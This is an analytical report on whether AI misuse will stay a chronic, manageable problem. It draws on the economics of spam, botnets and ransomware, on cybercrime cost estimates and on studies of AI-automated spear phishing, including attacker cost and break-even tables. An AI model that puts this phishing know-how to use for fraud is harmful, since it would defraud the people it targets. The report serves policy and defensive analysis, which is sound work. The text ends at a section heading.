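# Will AI misuse stay a chronic, managed problem? What the markets in spam, botnets and ransomware suggest

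## The question, and how the spam, botnet and ransomware businesses work

Spam, botnets and ransomware are forms of online crime that run as businesses. Spam is unsolicited bulk messaging, usually advertising or fraud. A botnet is a network of infected computers that one operator controls remotely and uses or rents out. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment to unlock it, and they now also threaten to publish stolen data. Spam has been a business since the 1990s, and botnets and ransomware for well over a decade, yet people still use email, shop online and keep their records on networked computers. AI misuse could likewise remain a steady run of scams and break-ins that never becomes ruinous, or it could produce events from which there is no recovery. The question is which outcome to expect from each kind of misuse.

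This report calls misuse endemic if it persists at a level society can absorb, and catastrophic if single events are so large or irreversible that society cannot absorb them and adapt afterwards. The two can be told apart by three tests.

The first is whether there is a limit to how much a single event can destroy. A phishing message, which tricks the reader into giving up a password, may empty one person's account, and a million such messages cause many separate losses rather than one collapse.

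Another test of whether a problem is managed is whether its victims can recover. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang et al., 2015) notes that American cardholders rarely bear the cost of a stolen card number themselves; it comes back as transaction fees and charges to merchants. Deaths can't be reversed, so an attack that kills many people fails this test even if everyone else recovers.

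The remaining test is whether defenders can learn from one attack before the next. They have to see the attack, survive it and have time to change something. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the example of internet worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine (*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Knight Institute, May 2026). Worms did billions of dollars of damage, and the industry responded with better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws.

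Misuse can be endemic in this sense even if a pensioner who loses her savings to a scam never gets them back, because the term describes the effect on society rather than on the individual victim. An endemic problem can also grow, since "endemic" describes how the harm arrives and what people can do about it and doesn't imply that the amount will stay the same. In *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* (February 2026), the policy researcher David Manheim says the internet crime losses recorded by the FBI are growing at around 40% a year, enough to double about every two years, yet he still calls the total "not catastrophic, unless the risk changes". Growth at that pace would eventually exceed any limit.

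### How each business makes money

Researchers know most about spam that sells medicines, because the owners of two Russian operations fell out, and they or their allies hacked each other and leaked the financial records. *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) uses the leaks to analyse more than $185 million of sales at three programmes, GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion. Every test order the researchers had earlier placed with the three programmes appears in the leaked databases, which is good evidence that the records are real.

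Each of the three was an affiliate programme, an arrangement in which one party supplies the product and independent partners find customers for a commission. A sale goes like this:

1. The programme builds an online pharmacy, finds a supplier (typically in India) to post the pills, and arranges card payments and customer service.
2. An affiliate advertises the shop, for instance by sending spam through a botnet or by manipulating search results.
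3. A reader clicks and orders. The programme charges the card and has the goods shipped.
4. The programme pays the affiliate 30–40% of the sale, usually through a quasi-anonymous online money service.

A programme can sign up hundreds of affiliates and let most of them fail, because an affiliate who brings in no buyers costs it nothing. If a programme closes, its affiliates can take their botnets to a competitor. Some of the buyers wanted the product. Thomas and colleagues cite an estimate that 20–40% of the revenue from emailed pharmacy advertising came from people who had opened their junk folder and clicked on links there.

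Botnet operators sell mainly to other criminals. *The Underground Economy of Spam* (Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, 2011) describes one such business, the Cutwail botnet, based on access that hosting companies gave the researchers to 16 of its servers. By one estimate, Cutwail sent nearly half of the world's spam at its peak in May 2009. Infection usually began with a small program that downloaded the spam software and a list of control servers. The infected machine then contacted a server, collected a message template, a list of addresses and sending instructions, and started sending spam. Customers ran their campaigns through a web page in Russian or English, which tested each draft against a common spam filter so that they could rewrite it until it got through. A support team helped customers who had trouble.

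On a private forum for spammers, the same researchers found services that would send email for $100–$500 per million messages. A customer who wanted to send more could rent a botnet able to send 100 million emails a day for $10,000 a month, or about $3 per million at full capacity.

Botnet operators lose usable machines quickly. About 90% of Cutwail's bots were on blacklists, which are shared lists of machines known to send spam, within 18 hours of coming online, and forum members complained of botnets that sometimes shrank by half in a day. Operators therefore kept buying fresh infections, at around $13 per thousand machines in Asia and $125 in the United States. Operators can also make money by using infected machines to flood a website with traffic until it fails, or to click on advertisements so that a sham publisher collects the fee.

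Ransomware needs no willing customer, since victims pay to recover their own data. CryptoLocker, the best-known early example, encrypted all the files on a computer and demanded $100–$400, in bitcoin or prepaid vouchers, for the key. In ransomware-as-a-service, which came later, a core group maintains the software and the brand while affiliates carry out attacks for a share of the ransom. An affiliate can buy login details for a company's network from a broker, get in, copy the data, encrypt the originals and demand payment in cryptocurrency. Europol, the EU's police agency, reports in *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) that extortionists rely less and less on encrypting files and more on threatening to publish them. Some also make cold calls or flood the victim's website with traffic.

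### The suppliers behind them

Hardly anyone in these trades now does the whole job alone. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces the change to early criminal tools, which were hard to use. Buyers needed help setting them up, and sellers found that they earned more by providing the tool and the help together as a service. This led to cybercrime-as-a-service, in which criminals sell or rent out tools and labour, so that no offender needs every skill.

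Thomas and colleagues divide the trade into profit centres, which take money from victims, and support centres, which sell to other criminals. They follow a spammer who sells fake designer handbags on Twitter. He buys ready-made accounts from a merchant. The merchant has paid for proxies to disguise where the sign-ups come from, for workers to solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors) and for phone numbers to receive confirmation texts. Other suppliers provide the web address and the hosting. The spammer posts links, and an affiliate programme takes the orders, charges the cards, deals with the factory and pays him a commission.

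Most of these inputs were cheap. The prices below are among those that Thomas and colleagues gathered from earlier studies and their own investigations.

| Service | Price |
|---|---|
| Blackhole, a kit that infects visitors to a web page through flaws in their browsers | $1,500 a year |
| 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs | $1–2 |
| 1,000 phone-verified Google accounts | $80–500 |
| 15,000–30,000 proxy addresses | $250 a month |
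| A very large traffic flood (100 gigabits per second) | $200 a day |

These are estimates based partly on advertised prices, and Thomas and colleagues warn that many underground shops are scams or wildly overpriced. The estimates also don't show how many criminals buy this way. Outsourcing makes it easier for newcomers to start, which is the main worry in *Plug and Prey?* (2018), a study of the same trade on anonymous online markets. It also makes each offender depend on several suppliers.

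### From bulk mail to ransomware affiliates

The sequence, with dates mostly from Thomas and colleagues, runs roughly as follows.

- 1990s: Bulk mailers handled everything themselves, from the address list to the warehouse.
- Early 2000s: Malware authors teamed up with spammers, who needed infected computers to hide where their mail came from.
- By 2007: Affiliate programmes such as GlavMed and SpamIt had separated the selling of goods from the advertising.
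- 2008–2011: Criminals used the same affiliate model for fake antivirus software, which showed a false warning of infection and charged $60–80 for a cure that did nothing.
- 2011: Sellers of ready-infected machines were distributing at least 60% of the most prevalent families of malicious software.
- 2012–2013: Ransomware took over from fake antivirus, whose affiliate programmes had abruptly ceased in 2011.
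- 2025: Europol observed more than 120 active ransomware brands, with the groups behind them adding services to attract affiliates.

### The prediction

The comparison leads to the prediction that AI misuse will settle at a level societies can manage if the restraints that held these markets down also bind the people who misuse AI. This prediction could fail if AI removes a restraint, for example by doing work that criminals used to have to pay for. It could also fail if the harm comes from people the restraints never affected, such as attackers who do not want money, or from a rare attack so large that ordinary cases are little help in predicting it.

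Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, April 2025) sets out the view closest to this prediction. They argue that whether a capability does harm depends on context, which the model often lacks. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketing campaign from a phishing attack, because the email becomes part of an attack only when the attacker combines it with other harmless-looking steps. They would therefore put the main defences downstream, where attacks arrive: mail filters, browser protections, secure operating systems and staff training. These defences were developed against human attackers, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to work against AI-assisted ones if defenders strengthen them. They also think AI often helps defenders more than attackers, since the owner of a system can search it for flaws before anyone else does.

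Their argument leads to a policy of resilience, which they define, after the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They contrast it with nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI. They consider such limits unenforceable, because the knowledge needed to train models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, and brittle, because a single leak or technical advance could undo them.

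In their May 2026 essay, the two write that the transition will not be smooth by default, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended. They concede that an attacker, unlike a company, can use AI without waiting for slow organisational change. Their case on misuse therefore rests on the balance between attack and defence and on investment in resilience. The worms they cite as a precedent mostly left behind computers that their owners could clean and restart, so the episode supports their prediction for attacks that people can recover from, but is much weaker evidence about other attacks.

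The early evidence from criminal forums fits the prediction. Hughes and colleagues found more of the existing trade "rather than a rupture". Critics of the prediction object on different grounds. Manheim argues that many systems have been safe only because attacking them was not worth the cost, and that cheap AI changes this. He calls the resulting danger "far less severe" than existential risk, so he mostly fears a much worse endemic problem. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying in May 2026, thinks AI differs in kind from earlier technologies because its dangerous abilities can emerge without even the developers expecting them. He thinks this justifies restrictions on what companies release. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes furthest. It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and will become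 so capable that reassurances about what it cannot do no longer hold. If this is right, the history of spam is a poor guide to anything after that point.

The restraints that may have kept spam, botnets and ransomware within bounds, or may do the same for AI misuse, are these:

- thin profit margins and the cost of reaching each victim
- criminals' dependence on payment systems
- the need for trust in a ransom deal, and victims' refusal to pay
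- takedowns, in which police, companies or courts seize or disable criminal infrastructure, along with the account bans and model safeguards (such as refusal training, filters and monitoring) that AI providers use
- the shortage of skilled labour, and competition among criminals
- the repair of software flaws before attackers exploit them

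## How much damage these markets have done

The prediction that AI misuse will settle at a manageable level assumes that spam, botnets and ransomware did. This is hard to check because criminals' earnings, victims' losses and spending on protection are different amounts that haven't moved together.

### Who pays for online crime

In 2011 the consultancy Detica estimated for the UK Cabinet Office that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year, about 1.8% of GDP. Few experts believed it, and the Ministry of Defence asked a group of academics for something better. Their answer was *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012), which keeps four amounts apart:

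- Criminal revenue is what offenders take in, before their expenses.
- Direct losses are what victims suffer, such as stolen money and the hours they spend resetting accounts.
- Indirect losses fall on society whether or not a particular attack succeeds. People avoid online banking, for instance, or pay to have infected computers cleaned.
- Defence costs include spam filters, antivirus software, fraud detection and police work, and also the nuisance of a genuine message lost in the junk folder.

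They calculate the total cost to society by adding defence spending to direct and indirect losses. They exclude criminal revenue because victims' losses already include it.

Anderson and colleagues also sort crimes by how far the internet has changed them. The table gives their 2012 estimates per citizen per year.

| Class of crime | Example | Direct cost per citizen | Defence and indirect costs |
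|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional crime that has moved online | Tax and welfare fraud | A few hundred dollars | Defence costs far less than the amount stolen |
| Crime whose methods the internet transformed | Payment card fraud | A few tens of dollars | Defence costs about as much as the losses; lost business costs several times more |
| Crime that the internet created | Fake antivirus software | Tens of cents | At least ten times what the criminals earn |

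The estimates in "Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" are meant to be reliable only to an order of magnitude, and even at that level they are inconsistent. The abstract puts the cost of card fraud and similar crimes at a few dollars per citizen, while the conclusion puts it at a few tens of dollars. The paper gives no grand total, because some of the largest entries are very rough guesses and people would quote the sum without the caveats.

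### What spam earned and what it cost

The botnet that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners around $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion. If the other two-thirds of spam paid equally well, botnet owners earned about $8 million in total, and defenders spent more than $120 for every dollar the owners earned.

Counting everyone who profited makes the ratio much smaller. Anderson and colleagues estimate that online sellers of unlicensed medicines, the goods that spam advertised most, took in at most $288 million in 2010. A billion dollars of filtering is about three and a half times that. Filters also stop phishing and malicious attachments, so not all of their cost should be attributed to the pill sellers.

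It is also hard to call the billion dollars a waste because spammers earned their $2.7 million with the filters on, and nobody knows what they would have earned without them. Anderson and colleagues still think the world spends its money badly. They estimate that it spent $3.4 billion a year on antivirus software and only $400 million on police work against cybercrime, and they would rather catch the few gangs behind most of the trouble. They may well be right, but catching gangs requires help from governments, and they say Russia did not cooperate enough for the spammers to be arrested.

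The gap is even wider for botnets. Anderson and colleagues estimate that botnet operators worldwide make single-digit millions of dollars a year, and that cleaning up infected machines costs users around $10 billion. The clean-up figure is a guess for Britain multiplied by twenty. But even if it is a hundred times too high, the owners of infected computers paid far more than the operators made.

A crime can therefore earn very little and still cost society a lot. If spam is a managed problem, it is because mail providers, employers and computer owners pay to manage it every year, and they have to keep paying even when the criminals' profits fall. AI misuse could follow the same course. Defenders would still have to filter scams that bring in almost nothing, and the cost of filtering could rise because there were more attempts.

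### What stayed stable up to 2019

Anderson, Barton and colleagues repeated the exercise seven years later in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). Smartphones had replaced PCs for most people and much computing had moved to the cloud, yet the costs per citizen were of the same order of magnitude in every class: low hundreds of dollars for traditional offences, tens of dollars for payment fraud and tens of cents for the new crimes. Defence against botnets and similar criminal infrastructure still cost each citizen tens of dollars a year. Victim surveys had confirmed their earlier guess that about half of all property crime now happens online.

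Payment fraud is the best evidence for a stable level. Its value more than doubled between the two studies, but it fell slightly as a share of all payments because people paid electronically much more. A shop or bank could treat fraud at that rate as a running cost.

Individual types of crime were much less steady. The talk *Plus Ça Change* (Clayton, 2019) reports that fake antivirus software had almost disappeared. Fraud through hacked office telephone systems had fallen from $4.96 billion to $3.88 billion a year, partly because calls had become cheaper. Over the same period, criminals took up business email compromise, in which they pose as a supplier or chief executive and persuade staff to send money to the wrong account. Losses from this fraud that victims reported to the FBI rose from $226 million in 2014 to $1.3 billion in 2018. They reached $2.9 billion in 2023 and have since levelled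 off, at $2.8 billion in 2024 and $3.0 billion in 2025.

Spam fell from about 80% of email in 2011 to about 47% in 2024, according to the security company Kaspersky. Its share of email is a poor measure of harm, because most spam never reaches an inbox and one convincing scam message to an accounts department can do more financial damage than a million advertisements for pills.

### Reported losses since 2015

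The longest current series comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from victims in the United States and some abroad. The figures below are from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) and are compared with US GDP, which was roughly $18 trillion in 2015 and $31 trillion in 2025.

| Year | Reported losses | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
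| 2015 | $1.1 billion | 0.006% |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | 0.020% |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 0.029% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 0.040% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 0.045% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 0.057% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 0.068% |

Reported losses as a share of US GDP have grown about elevenfold in ten years, though the 2025 share is slightly too high because people outside the United States account for almost $1.6 billion of that year's total. Growth has slowed a little. Manheim's figure of about 40% a year fits the period from 2020 to 2025, but the average since 2022 has been 27%, which doubles the total in three years rather than two. If reported losses kept growing by 27% a year while GDP grew by 5%, they would pass 1% of GDP in about fourteen years. Few trends last that long, though this one hasn't flattened yet.

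Most of the recent increase in reported losses comes from larger losses per complaint. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of complaints rose by 27%, to just over a million, while the average loss rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. Investment fraud accounts for much of the increase. Typically, a stranger befriends the victim online and steers them to a sham trading site that shows invented profits. Reported losses from investment fraud rose from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025, and that rise made up nearly half of the total increase over those two years.

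By comparison, the FBI recorded only $14 million of losses in its botnet category and $32 million in its ransomware category in 2025. Both figures leave out much of the damage. Botnet victims usually lose money through some other crime, such as fraud, and the FBI says that its ransomware figure excludes lost business, wages and repairs, and that some victims report no amount at all. (The section on ransomware covers ransom payments.) Still, the spam and botnet trades appear to have stayed small while fraud on the same networks grew quickly, so someone who looked only at the older trades would wrongly conclude that online crime had stabilised.

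Few of these victims get their money back. When the FBI hears of a fraudulent transfer early enough, it can ask banks to freeze the funds. In 2025, banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 such cases. That is a good success rate for those cases, but the frozen money equals only about 3% of the year's reported losses. Among complainants over 60 alone, 12,444 each lost more than $100,000.

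### The first count of AI-related complaints

The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its 2025 report. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Investment fraud made up $632 million of this and business email compromise $30 million. Sixteen ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and none recorded a loss.

These numbers are hard to interpret. A complaint counts as AI-related if the information in it refers to AI, so the category depends on what victims noticed. The FBI points out that many don't realise a chatbot wrote the messages they answered. The category could also include a fraudster who sold shares in an imaginary AI company without using AI. One year of data is also too little to show a trend. The figures show that people already lose substantial sums in scams where they suspect AI, but we can't tell from them how much people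 would have lost without it.

### How far to trust the numbers

Complaint figures miss most victims. A former head of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) said that its complaints in 2016 represented 10–12% of American cybercrime victims. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) could not find the basis for that claim, though British estimates are similar. The paper uses the reporting rate to estimate global losses, assuming that losses are proportional to GDP. World GDP is 3.8 times US GDP, so if victims report a tenth of their losses, the $16.6 billion reported to IC3 in 2024 implies about $630 billion worldwide. If they report nine-tenths, it implies about $70 billion. People who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain, which would make the $630 billion estimate too high.

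Surveys avoid this problem by asking a sample of people whether they have been victims, but a few answers can decide the result. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley made this criticism in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people represents the 267 million adults in the United States, and one respondent claims to have lost $50,000. That answer alone adds $50 to the average loss and more than $13 billion to the national total. It may be a lie or a misplaced decimal point, and because nobody can report a loss below zero, there are no opposite errors to cancel it. Anderson and colleagues had this work in mind when they called a widely used figure of $572 per victim of identity theft "extremely suspect". Newer surveys still have this problem. An Australian survey bases its average loss after recoveries on just 40 people, according to Lukosiute and colleagues.

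Totals from security companies and consultants are often less reliable, and the companies have an obvious interest in large numbers. The research firm Cybersecurity Ventures predicted that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion in 2025, roughly a tenth of world GDP. *Running the numbers* (2025), a blog post by the security company Barracuda, is sceptical of this figure, partly because Cybersecurity Ventures' long list of included costs ends with "plus other factors". Some large totals measure what attackers could destroy rather than what they did destroy. In 2018 the research institute RAND published models of this kind, with results as high as $22.5 trillion. One of them counts every asset a business owns, which RAND acknowledged would include a cornfield.

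However, a large total isn't necessarily wrong. The US standards agency NIST criticises estimates based on the assumption that cybercrime can't cost more than car crashes or petty theft. Unlike a burglar, who has to be in the house, a cybercriminal can reach a computer from anywhere in the world.

After reviewing 27 estimates, Lukosiute and colleagues estimated that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their total includes $200 billion lost by individuals, $200 billion in losses and repairs for businesses and public bodies, and $100 billion of further spending on defence. This is probably the most careful total available, but it is sensitive to its assumptions. For businesses, they took the average cost of a British firm's worst incident and tripled it to allow for all its other incidents, which they admit is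 a judgement call. For individuals, they used an American survey of six crimes and assumed that these made up 30% of all cybercrime against individuals. Using the 14% they give for 2024 would raise individuals' losses from $200 billion to about $440 billion.

Defence is only a fifth of this total, which seems to contradict the finding that defence costs far exceed what criminals take. Part of the difference comes from how spending is classified, since Lukosiute and colleagues assume that half of the roughly $200 billion spent on security each year goes on dealing with attacks after they happen. But the total also includes the large frauds against individuals that have grown a lot since 2012. The finding applies to spam and botnets and should not be extended to online crime in general.

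### What survives these problems

Botnet and spam operators earn far less than everyone else spends because of them, and no plausible error in the estimates would close the gap. The finding that payment fraud was stable as a share of payments also looks solid up to 2019, because banks have good records of both.

The rise in losses since 2015 is also real, unless the complaint data are misleading in some unusual way. Suppose victims reported 11% of losses in 2015, which would put the true US total at about $10 billion, and every victim reported in 2025. Losses would still have doubled, while GDP grew by about 70%. At any realistic reporting rate for 2025, losses grew by even more. So online crime as a whole has not settled at a stable level, even though several of the crimes within it have levelled off or shrunk.

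No precise estimate of the worldwide total is reliable, and neither is any estimate of AI's contribution to it. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that if AI raised cybercrime damage by 20%, the extra cost would be about $100 billion a year, a level of harm that some AI companies have treated as catastrophic in their safety policies. The uncertainty in the total is several times larger, so such an increase could go undetected in the aggregate figures. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for more direct signs, such as AI-written code in malware, talk of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in whom fraud operations hire.

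## Profit margins and the cost of reaching each victim

People who attack for money stop when the attacks no longer pay. An attempt is worth making if:

conversion rate × profit per success > cost per attempt + expected penalty

The conversion rate is the share of attempts that end in a sale, an infection or a payment. If one message in a thousand brings in $50, the average message brings in five cents, and a sender who spends six cents on each one loses money. The expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity.

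Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) that cost is the main thing holding attackers back. If attacks were free, he says, criminals would attack everyone all the time, and the question would be why there is so little spam rather than so much. He gives penalties little weight because he considers the risk of arrest negligible.

As long as attempts are profitable, more offenders join in and existing ones send more messages. The extra messages increasingly go to people who have already ignored similar offers or bought from someone else, so the conversion rate falls until another attempt makes no profit.

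If a filter stops half of the spam messages that used to get through, each message sent is worth half as much, and senders with high costs have to quit. The others may send more to make up for it. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) say in *Spamalytics* that content-based filters had this effect. So a filter can greatly reduce the spam people see without reducing the amount sent.

### Measuring the conversion rate from inside a botnet

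Kanich and colleagues wanted to know how often spam leads to a sale. Spammers don't publish this, so the researchers infiltrated a working botnet called Storm. Its worker machines sent the spam, a few master servers gave the orders, and proxy machines carried messages between them. Any infected computer that outsiders could reach became a proxy, so the researchers infected eight virtual machines of their own and waited for orders to pass through. Their software replaced the web addresses in some of the spam with addresses of sites they controlled. The people who received this spam would have received Storm's version anyway.

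One of the sites was a close copy of the online pharmacy that Storm advertised. When a visitor clicked the checkout button, the site showed an error page and the researchers counted a sale, though they couldn't tell whether the visitor would have paid. The table shows what happened to 26 days of pharmacy spam in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of addresses targeted |
|---|---|---|
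| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

About three-quarters of the messages never reached a mail server's filters, because the address was invalid or the server refused mail from a blacklisted machine. The researchers could not count how many of the rest reached an inbox, but they had planted test accounts in Storm's address lists. In those accounts, Gmail put about 7 in every 100,000 pharmacy messages in the inbox, Yahoo about 2, and Hotmail none. About one in 376 visitors to the site tried to buy something.

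That makes one sale for every 12.4 million messages. The average order was close to $100, and all 28 together came to $2,732. At the top quoted retail price of $80 per million messages, sending the spam would have cost about $28,000, or ten times the value of the sales. The sender would have kept only a commission of around 40–50% of those sales. At 50%, the commission would have been $1,366, or just under $4 per million messages. Pharmacy spam was therefore profitable only if sending it cost less than about a twentieth of that retail price.

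The owner of a botnet could do that, and Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam themselves. A customer renting a botnet could barely do it. Stone-Gross and colleagues found one for rent at $10,000 a month that could send three billion messages in that time. At Storm's conversion rate, a spammer renting it would have made a profit of about $1,800 a month on a 50% commission and lost almost $600 on a 40% commission. A 2% chance each month of an arrest that cost him $100,000 would have added an expected cost of $2,000 a month, more than the profit at the higher commission.

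These calculations combine prices from different years with a sample of only 28 sales. Allowing only for chance, the true average could be anywhere from about 19 to 40 sales, which puts the break-even price between $2.60 and $5.70 per million. Kanich and colleagues also warn against applying their rates to other campaigns. Rates varied widely even among Storm's own campaigns. Storm also sent fake greeting cards that asked people to download a program, and one message in 265,000 led someone to run it. That is about 47 times the success rate of the pharmacy spam, probably because the victim did not have to pay for anything.

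### Why most people escape targeted attacks

Spam is cheap because doubling the number of recipients adds very little to the cost. Most other attacks require some work on each victim. In spear phishing, for example, the attacker researches one person and writes a message to suit them. Such messages succeed more often, but the extra revenue has to cover the cost of the labour.

Researching each victim can't pay for itself in bulk email. *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (2010), a set of seminar slides on an earlier paper by Herley, gives the example of tailoring that makes messages 4.5 times as effective. The tailoring pays only if it adds less than $0.00002 to the cost of each message, which is too little to cover any research. In the paper itself, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley concludes that targeted attackers need victims who are worth far more than average,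 and need to be able to identify them.

This helps explain why so many careless people come to no harm. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, give the example of a bank customer whose password is his dog's name. Anyone determined to rob that customer could find out the name, but a thief who doesn't know which customers use their dog's name has to research all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding a dog's name takes a dollar's worth of labour, and that one name in 10,000 opens an account from which the thief gets $1,000. Researching a million customers would cost $1 million and bring in $100,000, so the thief doesn't try, and all the customers with bad passwords are safe.

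Some scams start with bulk email, which is cheap to send, but take much more work once people reply. In the "Nigerian" scam, a stranger offers the recipient a share of a fortune and then asks for money to release it. Each reply leads to a long correspondence, and the scammer's effort is wasted if the person becomes suspicious before paying.

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asks why the scammers keep naming a country that many readers associate with fraud. On one website that collects their emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. He argues that an absurd story puts off sceptical people, who would take up the scammer's time and never pay. A more believable email would attract more replies, and more victims too, but make less money.

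He derives this from a model in which C is the cost of working on one person and G is the net gain from someone who pays. Working on everyone is profitable only if the share of people who would pay is greater than C/(G + C), which is the earlier break-even condition without the penalty. If 1% of people would pay, G has to be more than 99 times C.

If pursuing everyone isn't profitable, the scammer has to guess who will pay. Herley considers a scammer who, given one person who would pay and one who wouldn't, picks the right one nine times out of ten. He gains nine times as much from someone who pays as he loses on someone who doesn't. If 10% of people would pay, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of them. If only 1% would, it reaches 34%, because finding the others would mean spending too much time on people who won't pay. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore leads to a 24-fold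 drop in actual ones.

Scammers also need savings. Suppose an attempt costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds. Even if the winnings cover the cost on average, the scammer has a 37% chance of spending $20,000 without finding a victim.

Herley did not test different emails on real people, so his explanation of the Nigerian emails is only plausible. Scammers who copied each other would produce the same pattern. The point about labour is better supported, because it follows from the costs, whatever the scammers intended.

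### What AI-written phishing costs and how well it works

AI can do much of this research and writing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers, mostly students and researchers, and recorded who clicked on the link. In a control group that received an ordinary spam email, edited to get past filters, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% for an email by human experts, and also 54% for emails that an AI system researched, wrote and sent by itself. Letting a person correct the AI's emails raised the rate only to 56%. The system's profiles of its targets were accurate in 88% of cases.

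The study's preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), reports that researching a person and writing to them by hand took about 34 minutes, measured on four targets. The AI system did the same work for about four cents per person. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the emails, a 2024 model far behind current ones.

With about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for the AI emails could be roughly 35% to 73%. The experiment also doesn't show that individual tailoring was necessary. The human experts sent everyone in their group the same invitation to join a research project, and it did just as well as the AI emails. That invitation suited students and researchers but would not have suited a more varied group.

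A much larger trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), tested AI-written phishing in the real working inboxes of 7,700 people through a university's phishing-awareness programme. The system started with only an email address, searched the web for information about the address's owner and wrote a message to match. According to the security-training company Phishing Tackle, these messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three cents each. This trial is probably a better guide to the value of tailoring than the smaller study, because it was larger and compared tailored phishing with generic phishing.

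More personal detail can make a phishing email more persuasive, but not if the detail is wrong. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. When the model was given only the person's workplace, participants said they would open the link in 32% of responses. This rose to 43% when it was also given the person's name, duties, a colleague and a shared project. But wrong details gave the emails away, as when one told someone who never wrote lesson plans to bring them. The participants knew that every message was fake, so the comparison between more and less detail is more useful than the percentages themselves, which don't measure how many people would click in real life.

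### Which victims come within reach

The preprint uses an average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour as the value of an attacker's time. At that wage, 34 minutes of work costs about $3.07, including a cent for the web domains attackers must keep replacing to get past filters. The AI email costs five cents, including the same cent for domains. The table shows how much an attacker must make from each victim for a tailored email to break even, ignoring penalties.

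| Emails that succeed | Profit needed per victim, by hand | Profit needed per victim, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $307 | $5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3,070 | $50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $30,700 | $500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $307,000 | $5,000 |

If one email in a thousand succeeds, an attacker working by hand profits only by targeting people from whom he can take more than $3,000. With AI, it is worth emailing anyone who would lose $50. The thief looking for dogs' names also makes a profit, because researching a million customers at three cents a name costs $30,000 and the thefts still bring in $100,000.

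Pill sellers gain nothing from cheap tailoring. If tailoring triples the response and costs three cents per message, it is worthwhile only if the generic message already earned at least 1.5 cents. Storm's pharmacy messages earned the sender about 0.0004 cents each. Cheap tailoring is useful for fraud, where one success can be worth hundreds or thousands of dollars, but much less useful for advertising.

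The preprint estimates profits by assuming that a successful phish is worth $136 and that between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to one, with 2.35% as the middle value. These percentages come from ordinary online marketing, because nobody has good figures for phishing. At the middle value, an AI email brings in $1.72 on average, or about $1.58 after paying for the AI, the domain and a minute of someone's time. An email that takes an expert half an hour loses about a dollar. The attacker would have to target about 10,200 people to recover the estimated $16,120 cost of building the system, or 54,000 if only 0.6% of clicks succeed.

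The comparison is unfair to the human experts because it counts half an hour of their time for every recipient, although they wrote one email for the whole group. If that half-hour were divided among 25 recipients, the experts would have made about $1.61 per recipient, slightly more than the AI. So AI has the advantage mainly where each victim needs a different message. The estimate also leaves out the work of turning a click into money, which, according to the preprint, makes all the profits look too high. Banks can reverse many transfers, however well AI writes the emails.

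None of these experiments tested the long conversations in which scammers win someone's trust and extract money. Herley's model suggests what would happen if AI made those conversations cheap. In one of his cases, 1% of people would pay and the scammer reaches 34% of them. If the cost of working on each person fell to an eleventh, the best strategy would reach 82%. The scammer would have 2.4 times as many victims, but would work on about 19% of the population instead of 1.6%. Most of the extra effort would go on people who would never pay, because they would now be cheap enough to try. Scammers would also have less reason to put off sceptics with an absurd story, so their emails should become more believable.

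### Does being a poor target still protect anyone?

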